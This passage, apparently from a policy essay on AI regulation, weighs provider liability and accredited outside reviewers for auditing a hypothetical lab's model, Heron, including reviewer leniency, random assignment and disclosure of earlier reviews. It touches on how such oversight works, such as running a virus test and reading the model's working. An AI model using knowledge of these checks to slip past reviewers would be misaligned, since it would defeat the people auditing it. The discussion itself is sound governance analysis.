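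Provider liability is also a weak remedy for a captured regulator, because the same regulator would probably enforce the penalties against providers. Victims could sue without the regulator's help, but only after they had been harmed. A regulator's slowness is a better reason to involve providers, although each provider would also need time to build a team.

A more promising version would let providers hire accredited outside reviewers. One team could then serve several providers, so Larkfield would explain Heron once instead of five times. The provider would only have to confirm that the reviewer was accredited and that the report covered this run, which is again a credential check. If the provider were still liable for a bad report, it would at least have a reason to choose a good reviewer.

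Outside reviewers have their own reason to be lenient, since they want to be hired again. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, even the most established certifiers have repeatedly been accused of self-dealing, laxity and collusion. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies should get credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent. In *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, Choi (1998) proposes letting certifiers make a binding commitment to the government about how accurate their screening will be, with civil or even criminal penalties for falling short.

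While specialists disagree about which AI models are dangerous, a reviewer could hardly promise to catch 90% of the dangerous ones. It could instead promise to follow a procedure, such as running the virus test itself and reading what Heron wrote while answering. The regulator could assign reviewers at random so that neither Larkfield nor its provider could pick a lenient one. It could also require Larkfield to disclose every earlier review, so that Larkfield couldn't keep paying for new ones until it passed.
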